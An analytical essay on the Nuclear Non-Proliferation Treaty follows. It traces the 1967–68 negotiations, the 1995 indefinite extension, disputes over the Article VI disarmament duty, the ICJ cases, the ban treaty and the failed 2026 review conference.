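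De Klerk took office in 1989, a few months after Cuba had begun to withdraw from Angola, and ordered the dismantling early in 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and IAEA inspectors later went through years of plant records to check that nothing was missing. Many observers suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. Both explanations fit the timing, and neither has much to do with the fairness of the NPT, whose terms in 1991 were the same ones South Africa had refused for two decades.

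The unequal order did become an issue later. South Africa kept under safeguards the enriched uranium from its bombs, and governments led by the African National Congress have turned down American requests to give it up.

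## What the states without the bomb were promised in 1968

The terms that South Africa refused until 1991 go back to an Irish proposal. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, and he raised the issue every year until the Assembly adopted a resolution unanimously in 1961. The United States was reluctant at first because it wanted to protect its nuclear arrangements with NATO allies. It backed the 1959 resolution but withheld its support in 1960, even though NATO members Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted in favour.

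These details come from the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a once-secret history by Robert Lambert, an official at the agency that handled the American side of the talks. Lambert is unusually frank about American tactics, but he mostly gives other governments' views as American diplomats reported them.

Under Aiken's 1961 formula, states with nuclear weapons would promise to keep control of them and not to pass on the information needed to make them. The others would promise not to make or acquire them. These promises later became Articles I and II of the NPT. The formula offered states without the bomb only each other's restraint in return, which for many of them was worth having.

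The states without the bomb began to ask for more after China's test in October 1964. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966) records that the Assembly adopted resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965. The resolution set out five principles for a treaty. The best known called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The Assembly also wanted the treaty to have no loopholes and to be a step towards disarmament. It did not define an acceptable balance, so governments could support the principle without agreeing on what it required.

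### How the draft changed

The talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned ones. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly. Goldschmidt recalls in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that France refused to take its seat. China belonged to neither the committee nor the UN.

On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen presented identical drafts. They had combined the Irish formula with a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and left the article on inspection blank because they could not agree on it. The treaty would last for ever, with a single review conference after five years. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as a declaration of intention.

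American officials knew that this was not enough. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* quotes memoranda in which they wrote that states without the bomb had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico, which had just led the talks on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, proposed the most important changes on 19 September. After the two chairmen rewrote most of them, these changes became the basis of Articles IV to VII, on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament and regional treaties.

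The disarmament clause changed the most between versions. Every version included general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing all national armed forces except those a country needs to keep order at home.

| Version | Who must negotiate | What they must negotiate about |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, September 1967 | Nuclear-weapon states, "with all speed and perseverance" | A ban on all tests, an end to making nuclear weapons, the destruction of all stockpiles, and general and complete disarmament |
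| Soviet suggestion, early October 1967 | Nuclear-weapon states, with the same urgency | An end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and general and complete disarmament |
| American suggestion, 5 October 1967 | All parties, with no mention of speed | "Verifiable" agreements on the arms race and disarmament, and general and complete disarmament |
| Joint draft, 18 January 1968 | All parties | "Effective measures" on the arms race and disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament |
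| Joint draft with Sweden's changes, 11 March 1968 | All parties | The same, but ending the arms race "at an early date" and with nuclear disarmament named |

Mexico had wanted a list of measures that others could check off. Both chairmen opposed any list. American diplomats later told Romania, truthfully, that they could not agree with the Soviet Union on what to include. But Lambert also notes that the American joint chiefs of staff and the Atomic Energy Commission had by then turned against a complete test ban. The change from "nuclear-weapon state" to "all parties" received less attention, but it gave Luxembourg the same duty to negotiate under Article VI as the United States, which makes it harder to say who is in breach.

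In February 1968, Sweden won back some of what had been lost. Britain won back a little more by having the review conferences consider the purposes of the preamble as well as the articles. The Soviet delegate had at first resisted the British change because the preamble's commitment to general disarmament was unlikely to be fulfilled soon. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, replied that many governments saw the change as a substitute for specific disarmament measures.

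Mexico wanted states with nuclear technology to have a "duty to contribute" to developing its peaceful uses elsewhere. The Americans feared an open-ended financial commitment and changed this to a duty to cooperate in contributing. Amendments made during the General Assembly debate in the spring of 1968 extended Article IV to equipment and materials and added a reference to the needs of developing areas. The article did not specify an amount of aid before or after these amendments.

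Article V promised cheap, non-discriminatory access to nuclear explosions for digging canals or harbours. Mexico's text, in a cable that the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments* reproduces, would also have stopped suppliers from withholding the service for "extraneous considerations", but the chairmen left that out. The United States had already spent large sums without developing a satisfactory device, and no such service ever began.

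### Twenty-five years instead of for ever

America's allies did more than the non-aligned countries to limit the treaty's duration. In August 1967 the Italian ambassador, Egidio Ortona, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent promise by states without the bomb would imply a political disparity with the nuclear powers. Italy wanted a renewable 15-year term, though President Giuseppe Saragat said in September that the treaty should run for 20 years. West Germany had similar worries. The Soviet Union would not consider a term shorter than 25 years.

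The American delegation worked out two alternatives in October. In the first, a conference after 25 years would decide by majority vote whether parties could leave. In the second, each party would be free to leave after that conference. The delegation noted that Germany and Italy would not regard the first as a real right to leave, because no government could use it alone. Washington proposed the second, but in January 1968 the Soviets struck out the sentences that let each party leave. The remaining text became Article X, under which a majority of the parties would decide after 25 years whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

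The article did not include a third choice, letting the treaty lapse. In December 1967 the Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev asked what would happen if the conference could not decide. The American delegation answered that the treaty would stay in force until the conference decided.

Japan asked for a review conference every five years. The Soviets disliked the idea and suggested letting the nuclear powers veto any call for one. An American negotiator, Samuel De Palma, objected that this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. Under the final text, a majority of the parties can call a conference every five years.

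### Three requests that failed

States without the bomb did not get a disarmament timetable. Romania, the only communist member of the committee to oppose the draft, came closest to proposing one. It wanted the nuclear powers to adopt specific measures within five years, and the parties to meet and decide what to do if they had not. Burma wanted a series of "tangible steps", beginning with a test ban. The chairmen rejected both proposals. The United States told India that listing measures would lead to contention and perhaps return the talks to stalemate. That may be right, but the disagreement was mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and everyone else suffered for it.

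The states without the bomb also asked for security assurances, which are promises that nuclear-armed states will not attack them, or will help them if they are attacked. Nigeria wanted the treaty itself to require nuclear powers to help a threatened state. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead offered a Security Council resolution and matching declarations outside the treaty. The US government told its negotiators that these "would create no new security commitments". When a British diplomat asked Foster whether the text was meant to imply that military help was possible without committing to it, Foster said yes.

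A promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them looked easier, since it would have required nothing unless a war came, but planning for war in Germany prevented agreement. A later part of Lambert's history, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) also released, describes the Soviet and American proposals. The Soviets would spare only states with no nuclear weapons on their soil, which excluded West Germany. The Americans would spare only states that were not taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help, which excluded Soviet allies in a European war. Neither government would accept the other's exception, so they dropped the promise in February 1968. A Swedish delegate said the remaining package was a very small result for so much effort.

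The third request was for equal inspection. India and Burma wanted international controls on every party, and Sweden proposed that the nuclear powers gradually open their civil plants to inspection. Article III requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The United States and Britain volunteered for inspection of their civil activities, but the Soviet Union did not. American diplomats told India that requiring inspections of all nuclear powers would keep one essential country out of the treaty, evidently meaning the Soviet Union.

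West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries got more of what they wanted on inspection. They already had a common system, Euratom, and after more than a year of argument the chairmen worded Article III so that the IAEA could check Euratom's work instead of replacing it. These countries had nuclear industries and allies in Washington, and West Germany's signature mattered more to the treaty than almost any other.

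### The people who said no

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, told the committee in May 1967 that countries with civil nuclear industries "can tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. By the autumn he was also attacking the weapons clauses. He pointed out that the draft treaty did not stop one nuclear power from helping another, and that it allowed nuclear powers to station weapons abroad and train foreign troops to use them. He thought every party, including the nuclear powers, should promise not to make nuclear weapons.

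Trivedi also objected to tying security assurances to treaty membership, calling them a "reward" for joining. His government then lost interest in the assurances. Brajesh Mishra, an Indian diplomat at the UN, said privately that events in the Middle East and Vietnam had shown they were meaningless. In April 1968 a cabinet committee decided not to sign. Security seems to have influenced the decision, since India had a nuclear-armed neighbour outside the treaty and had just failed to find a guarantee it trusted, but the American embassy attributed it entirely to domestic politics.

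Brazil attacked the draft within a week after it appeared. Brazil's delegate, Antonio Azeredo da Silveira, called the draft "one-sided" and "discriminatory" because it dealt with new arsenals and ignored the growth of existing ones. In April 1968 Brazil sent other governments a list of five defects, complaining that the draft lacked the "acceptable balance" of obligations called for in resolution 2028 and any "real and tangible commitment" to disarm. American diplomats soon heard that Latin American governments were impressed.

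João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a Brazilian ambassador, told the Americans in May that his country did not want a 25-year technological freeze. He said the treaty served France and China even if they never signed, because it would keep Germany and Japan from arming. A few years later he made the broader argument he is remembered for, that the treaty was part of a "freezing of world power" in which only strong nations counted as adult and responsible.

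Brazil's technical complaint, that the treaty denied it the right to build nuclear explosives for engineering, was weaker than its political one. Rusk replied that he could not see how a device that could move a mountain differed from one that could remove a city. He was right, and India's 1974 test, which India called peaceful, showed why the exception would have ruined the treaty.

West German conservatives used even harsher language. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called the treaty a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions, after the peace terms imposed on Germany in 1919. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of heavy industry. Both men were exaggerating, but the West German government's official complaints were more precise. In a memorandum of March 1968, it asked for more concrete disarmament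 duties and a ban on nuclear blackmail. It also worried that NATO members could leave the alliance from 1969, while the treaty would bind West Germany for 25 years.

China, which already had the bomb, accused the superpowers of collusion and of denying other countries the right to develop nuclear weapons. France refused to sign the treaty but told the General Assembly that it would behave as if it had. Both would have qualified as nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty would have placed few restrictions on them. They joined in 1992.

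### Why most states signed

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. On 1 July the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other states signed it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

Most of the signatories gave up little by promising to forgo the bomb, since they had no prospect of one, and they gained if their neighbours also went without. Rusk appealed to this second point when he wrote to Israel, which did have a prospect of a bomb, that its vital interest was to keep such weapons from its neighbours, but Israel did not sign. Membership also gave poorer countries a claim, though a vague one, to civil nuclear technology.

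Allies with a real option to build the bomb needed more persuading. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up that option for 25 years. His officials worried about falling behind India or Japan if either withdrew from the treaty, so they asked how close to a bomb it would let Australia come. The Americans answered that the treaty allowed a peaceful programme to enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards, but did not allow building a prototype. This interpretation made signing easier for any state with a strong nuclear industry, and it is one reason the treaty leaves countries like Japan so close to being able to make a bomb.

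States also came under some pressure to join. Foster recommended warning Brazil that openly attacking the treaty would put American nuclear cooperation in doubt, though Washington decided against an overly harsh reaction. A Canadian envoy suggested to Indian officials that staying out might harm relations with Canada, India's main nuclear supplier, but this only angered them. India and Brazil both stayed out without serious punishment at the time, so a fairly strong state could refuse. A small state that depended on American or Soviet aid probably had less choice.

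### What each side put in

| Article | Promise | Who carries it | How others can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others get them | Nuclear-weapon states | No inspection |
| II | Not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Inspection under Article III |
| III | To accept safeguards, and to export nuclear material only under safeguards | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept them; all parties control exports | The IAEA inspects and can report to the Security Council |
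| IV | To share peaceful technology | All parties, especially those able to help | No amounts, no schedule |
| V | To share the benefits of peaceful explosions | All parties, in practice nuclear-weapon states | A further agreement, which never came |
| VI | To negotiate on disarmament | All parties | No date, no inspector; debate at review conferences |

Article I restricted the nuclear powers mostly in their dealings with one another. The United States had planned a jointly owned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, partly to give West Germany a share, and the Soviet Union insisted that any treaty rule this out. Otherwise the article barred them from something they rarely wanted to do. The states without the bomb made exact promises in Articles II and III, which inspectors can check, but what they receive in return depends largely on the good will of the states that promised it.

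Governments still disagree about whether the exchange was a bargain. According to Miller (2012), in *Nuclear Collisions*, many Western officials regard stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as the treaty's purpose and the rest as secondary, while most non-nuclear-weapon states see disarmament and peaceful technology as equal parts of the deal. The negotiating record partly supports both views. An American note to other governments in August 1967, published by the National Security Archive, placed Articles I and II "at the core of the draft treaty", and the disarmament article did not yet exist. But the chairmen added that article because they needed signatures. If one side requires a clause before it will agree, the clause is part of the deal, even if the other side keeps it vague.

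Weaker states had more influence on the treaty's text than its reputation suggests, but less of a voice in the procedure. Mexico, Sweden, Japan and Italy all changed the text. But the chairmen refused to reopen Articles I and II, and they discussed amendments in private for weeks without telling the countries that had proposed them. At an informal meeting in November 1967, the Romanian delegate said that dialogue had been non-existent. A Swedish delegate told the Americans privately that the non-aligned countries shared this view and felt a deep and growing resentment.

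States without the bomb had planned their own conference for March and April 1968 to discuss security assurances and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to the U.S. Department of State history, the two superpowers feared demands there that they could not accept. They agreed to support the conference if it met in August, then made sure that the treaty was open for signature by 1 July, so the conference could no longer change the text when it met.

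### 1995: the end of the time limit

The disagreement about the bargain continued at the review conferences. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, at the first conference, in 1975, the three nuclear powers then in the treaty thought the main task was to bring in more members and strengthen safeguards, while most non-aligned countries wanted to examine how all members had carried out the treaty. The 1980 conference broke down over disarmament, as the Acronym Institute recounts.

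When the 25 years ended in 1995, the parties met in New York in April and May to decide the treaty's future and review its record. The United States, Russia and most Western countries wanted it to last indefinitely. Selezneva (2025) notes that most of the opposition came from non-aligned states, many of which were unhappy with the slow pace of disarmament and had high hopes for the talks on a complete test ban that began in January 1994. Some of these states preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have given them another vote in 2020.

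The opponents' position was weaker than it looked. Extension needed a simple majority of all parties, and a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension soon had more than a hundred sponsors, enough to pass. American diplomats had spent months lobbying in capitals. Refusing to extend the treaty would also have freed the opponents' own neighbours from their promises not to acquire the bomb. But supporters did not want a narrow vote that would leave dozens of countries feeling outvoted on their own security. South Africa, a member for less than four years, supported indefinite extension and proposed linking it to principles by which parties could measure progress.

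The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, brought the two sides together on a package of three decisions, which the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May. The first strengthened the review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in most of the years between. The second listed principles and objectives, including a test ban treaty by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. The third extended the treaty. Its text, reproduced by America's Best History, mentions the other two decisions in the preamble and states that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" because a majority wanted it to.

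Arab states also would not accept a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it with nuclear weapons. Egypt pressed hardest, and in response the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and urging all states in the region to join the NPT. It did not name Israel, set a date or specify who would organise the talks. The extension decision does not mention the resolution, but Arab governments have always regarded the resolution as part of the deal.

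States without the bomb gave up the treaty's time limit immediately and permanently, and almost all they received in return was promises about future negotiations. The extension decision did not allow them to restore the limit if the test ban failed or Israel did not join the treaty. In the 1940s the Soviet Union had refused to give up its secrecy first for much the same reason, though it had a bomb programme to fall back on.

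The loss to the states without the bomb is easy to overstate. A threat to end the treaty in 2020 would have worked only if a majority was prepared to carry it out, and most of them wanted the treaty to survive. They could more realistically have threatened to renew it for only five or ten years at a time, demanding progress before each renewal. That would have given the nuclear powers a regular deadline, but it might also have encouraged some states to prepare for the treaty's end.

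After 1995 a dissatisfied party could still withhold consensus at a review conference or withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty's original time limit had let weak states use their numbers, because Fiji's vote on extension counted as much as Japan's. The threat of withdrawal gives Fiji far less influence than Japan, whose departure would alarm governments across Asia.

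## Whether the nuclear-weapon states kept their promise to disarm

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons is bound not to acquire them as soon as it joins. Article III also requires it to open talks with the IAEA on inspections by that day, and to bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. The nuclear-weapon states can fulfill their side of the treaty later, because Article VI sets no date for their promise to disarm.

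The nuclear-weapon states can always say it is not yet time to disarm, and the other states cannot prove them wrong because the two sides never agreed on a date. The states that promised not to build the bomb also cannot easily go back on that promise in response. A state that builds a bomb in protest, or leaves the treaty, probably does more harm to its neighbours, who kept their word, than to the United States or Russia.

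### Two readings of Article VI

Each party to the NPT "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The early date applies only to ending the arms race.

The nuclear-weapon states have generally preferred to read the promise narrowly, as a duty to negotiate, which a state can keep by negotiating seriously even if the talks fail. A broader reading also requires the parties to achieve disarmament.

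The International Court of Justice (1996) adopted the broad reading in an advisory opinion. It held that Article VI obliges states to "achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament, by negotiating in good faith. All 14 judges, including those from the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, agreed that states must "bring to a conclusion" such negotiations.

The Court's unanimity is impressive, but its opinion is not binding, and the UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, not about disarmament. It is also somewhat odd for a state to owe a result that no state can produce alone. Perhaps the most defensible position lies between the two readings: a state breaks Article VI if it refuses to negotiate, or negotiates with no intention of agreeing. That standard is easier to meet than the Court's, but a state that does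 nothing still fails to meet it.

The judges split seven to seven on the question the Assembly did ask, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. It mentioned both every state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, records an objection from the Chinese judge, Shi Jiuyong, who thought deterrence should carry no legal weight because the states that rely on it are powerful but few, and all states are equal in law. If survival can excuse using the weapon, it can presumably excuse it for India or Israel too, so the Court's doubt about survival does not favour the five.

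### The Marshall Islands go to court

The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. The Court can hear such a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and only three of the nine, Britain, India and Pakistan, had accepted it in advance.

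Of the three states sued, only Britain was a party to the NPT. The Marshall Islands argued that Britain had started no disarmament talks, declined to cooperate with other states' initiatives and was replacing its weapons. Britain replied that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued. The summary of the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) reports that the judges split eight to eight and the president's casting vote went to Britain. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other opposed its conduct. The islands had made their clearest accusation in a speech at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014. Britain had not attended, and the majority also found the speech too general because it criticised all nuclear-armed states without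 specifying what Britain had done. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the Court dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan by nine votes to seven.

The judges from Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States all voted to accept Britain's objection. The only other judges to do so came from Japan and Italy, which rely on American nuclear protection. It would be unfair to infer too much from this, because judges do not represent their governments and those from Australia and Slovakia voted against the objection. The French president of the Court also explained that he felt bound by its recent decisions despite his earlier reservations. The vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, dissented, partly because he regarded the awareness test as new.

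The islands could in theory have sent Britain a letter of complaint and sued again. But in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and are taking part. No court has ruled on whether a particular state has broken Article VI, and it is hard to see how one could now.

### The record in warheads

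The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT entered into force in 1970. That number nearly doubled by its peak in 1986, so the treaty did not end the arms race at an early date. The number has since fallen by 83 per cent from the peak, to about two thirds below the 1970 level.

Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to reduce their long-range forces. They also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty. Article VI probably had little to do with these cuts. They still went toward fulfilling the promise to disarm, but the reason for them matters to anyone counting on further cuts.

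Some of the cuts would also be fairly easy to reverse. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. Russia has about 1,020 retired warheads left to dismantle and takes apart an estimated 50 to 200 a year.

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell by 144 in the year to January 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). But Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber those that Russia and the United States dismantle. They estimate that 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at air bases in January 2026, about 100 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert.

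Neither the United States nor Britain is planning for a world without nuclear weapons, though both could still change course. The US Air Force now expects to keep its current land-based missiles until at least 2050 because their replacement is late. Britain is buying aircraft to carry American nuclear bombs, a role its air force gave up in 1998.

### The thirteen steps

At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed by consensus on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. In one, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The steps were the closest the other parties had come to getting the list of measures that Mexico wanted in 1967, and the undertaking separated nuclear disarmament from the remote goal of abolishing national armies. The table compares some of the steps with what followed.

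| What the parties agreed in 2000 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force soon | Not in force; China, Russia and the United States are among nine states holding it up |
| No test explosions in the meantime | None of the five has announced one since 1996, but the United States accuses China of a test in 2020 and has threatened to resume its own |
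| Complete within five years a treaty against producing fissile material for weapons | Negotiations never got under way |
| Bring the START II treaty on long-range weapons into force, conclude START III, and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002; START II never took effect and the two sides never concluded START III |
| Make reductions irreversible | Large stocks of plutonium cores remain in storage |
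| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy | SIPRI finds that states are relying on them more |

The steps were political commitments without legal force, and the administration of George W. Bush soon stopped supporting all of them. The parties reaffirmed them in 2010 and added an action plan. No review conference has agreed on anything of substance since then.

### After New START

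The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for a while so that the two sides could negotiate a new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned this down without trying to negotiate a replacement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.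 In late September Putin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

China refuses to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller, with about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia. At the 2026 review conference its delegate, Sun Xiaobo, accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. States without the bomb make a similar complaint about China. Its smaller arsenal justifies rejecting equal cuts now, but not refusing to talk, since Article VI requires every party to negotiate and China is still adding warheads.

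The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, wants all five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their forces while they negotiate. A freeze would be simpler than a treaty on reductions. But it would preserve the present ratios between their arsenals, so China would probably want American and Russian cuts to follow.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks and gave no time frame. Trump spoke of exploring reductions, but the three largest nuclear-weapon states made no joint commitment to reduce their arsenals. In a 2022 joint statement,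 all five nuclear-weapon states had at least named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

### The case for the defence

The five nuclear-weapon states first cite the cuts in nuclear arsenals, which are large by any measure. Britain and France have roughly halved their arsenals since the end of the Cold War, and France closed its test site and dismantled the plants that made its fissile material. The cuts are good evidence against the claim that the five have done nothing, but weaker evidence against the charge that they have stopped disarming, because almost all the cuts were made more than fifteen years ago.

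A more serious defence is that disarmament depends on security conditions. The United States cannot safely disarm while Russia threatens its neighbours and China expands its arsenal, and no American president could persuade the Senate otherwise. This is largely true, and would be even if all five governments sincerely wanted to disarm. But the nuclear-weapon states create many of these conditions through their quarrels with one another, and states without the bomb can do little to change them. Only the nuclear-weapon states can use this excuse, since a threatened state without the bomb may not build one unless it leaves the treaty.

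Bad conditions have not always prevented agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the example of the 1985 review conference. Arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, but the United States and the Soviet Union still worked together for a consensus.

Governments also defend themselves by pointing to other parties' violations. At the end of the 2026 conference, the American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator". A breach by Iran would be a reason for stronger inspections, and perhaps for keeping some deterrent, but it would not explain why the United States and Russia are not holding talks with each other. More than 180 states promised to go without nuclear weapons, and only a handful have faced serious accusations of cheating.

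Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. This seems right now even on the narrow reading, because no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits on their arsenals. The verdict over the whole life of the treaty should vary by state. The United States and Russia negotiated real reductions from 1987 to 2010. Britain and France reduced their arsenals on their own, though both have since changed direction. China has done neither, but it started with far fewer weapons to give up.

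### A ban without the owners

After 2010 a group of governments, including Austria, Mexico and Norway, tried to shift the debate from the security of the states that had nuclear weapons to the people the weapons would harm. They held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. Delegates heard evidence that no state or aid agency could cope with even one nuclear explosion in a city. All five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, went to Vienna.

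The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, although treaties already banned biological and chemical ones. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), a post by a physicians' campaign against nuclear war, attributes the General Assembly's 2016 call for negotiations on the ban treaty to this finding and to Article VI.

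The talks were held under the General Assembly, which decides by majority, unlike an NPT review conference. The nuclear-armed states therefore could not stop them by refusing to attend. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids every party to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join before it disarms if it takes its weapons out of service immediately and destroys them by a fixed deadline, which the parties have set at ten years at most. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no such deadline. The parties to the prohibition treaty have not yet appointed an authority to verify the destruction.

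By late 2025, 99 states had signed or joined, and more than 70 of them were full parties. They include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Indonesia and Nigeria, as well as South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both once had nuclear weapons on their soil. The nuclear-armed states, the rest of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia have stayed out.

In 2017 the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend ever to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, because it ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary. If their allies joined, they would have to give up American nuclear protection, which most of them value more than legal equality. Critics also complain that the treaty does not require the IAEA's stronger form of inspection, and that it could draw support away from the NPT. The complaint about inspections has some merit, but it is less persuasive from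 governments that stayed away from the talks, where they could have asked for stronger inspections.

The ban has not removed any warheads. Most of its parties gave up little by joining, since the NPT already forbade them to have nuclear weapons. But the ban gave them a rule that makes no exception for the five, and they wrote it without needing the five's permission. It is unclear whether this will ever put real pressure on a state that has nuclear weapons. Pressure would most likely come through public opinion in allied democracies, but opinion there has been moving towards nuclear protection since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

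### Three conferences without a document

The ban's supporters also kept working inside the NPT, with less success. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, an unmet goal from 1995. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over its references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied.

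The NPT review conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 began with low expectations. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented a draft early to leave time for bargaining. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together in the following weeks to remove specific commitments on disarmament, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight.

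The United Nations published a list of wording that delegates had removed or weakened since the first draft. It included passages on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START. Delegates also cut the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, which had answered the main fear about the extension in 1995. In the last draft, the parties would have asked the five nuclear-weapon states for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The other parties kept one passage that the United States opposed, a call on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban.

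The conference broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet did not put the text to a decision, so no government had to block it in public. Other disputes could also have prevented agreement. Russia had opposed paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, and Viet's decision to drop them annoyed South Korea, Japan and several European states.

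None of the three conferences formally failed over disarmament, but the parties were not necessarily close to agreeing on it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day, argues that the quarrels of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts, and that by the end few of the NPT's traditional supporters cared much whether the 2026 text passed. Ireland, also speaking for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states after showing a good deal themselves.

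The most practical proposal in the draft was that the nuclear-weapon states report on their own conduct and discuss the reports with the other parties. Earlier versions would have required this in every review cycle. The last version required it in only one cycle and moved the discussion to a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks probably meant a session without campaigners or international organisations. When the conference failed, the United States proposed adopting the reporting proposal separately, and Japan agreed. Russia, China and Iran refused, so the five nuclear-weapon states have no new duty to report on their conduct before the next conference, in 2031.

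## Who is inspected and who may buy the technology

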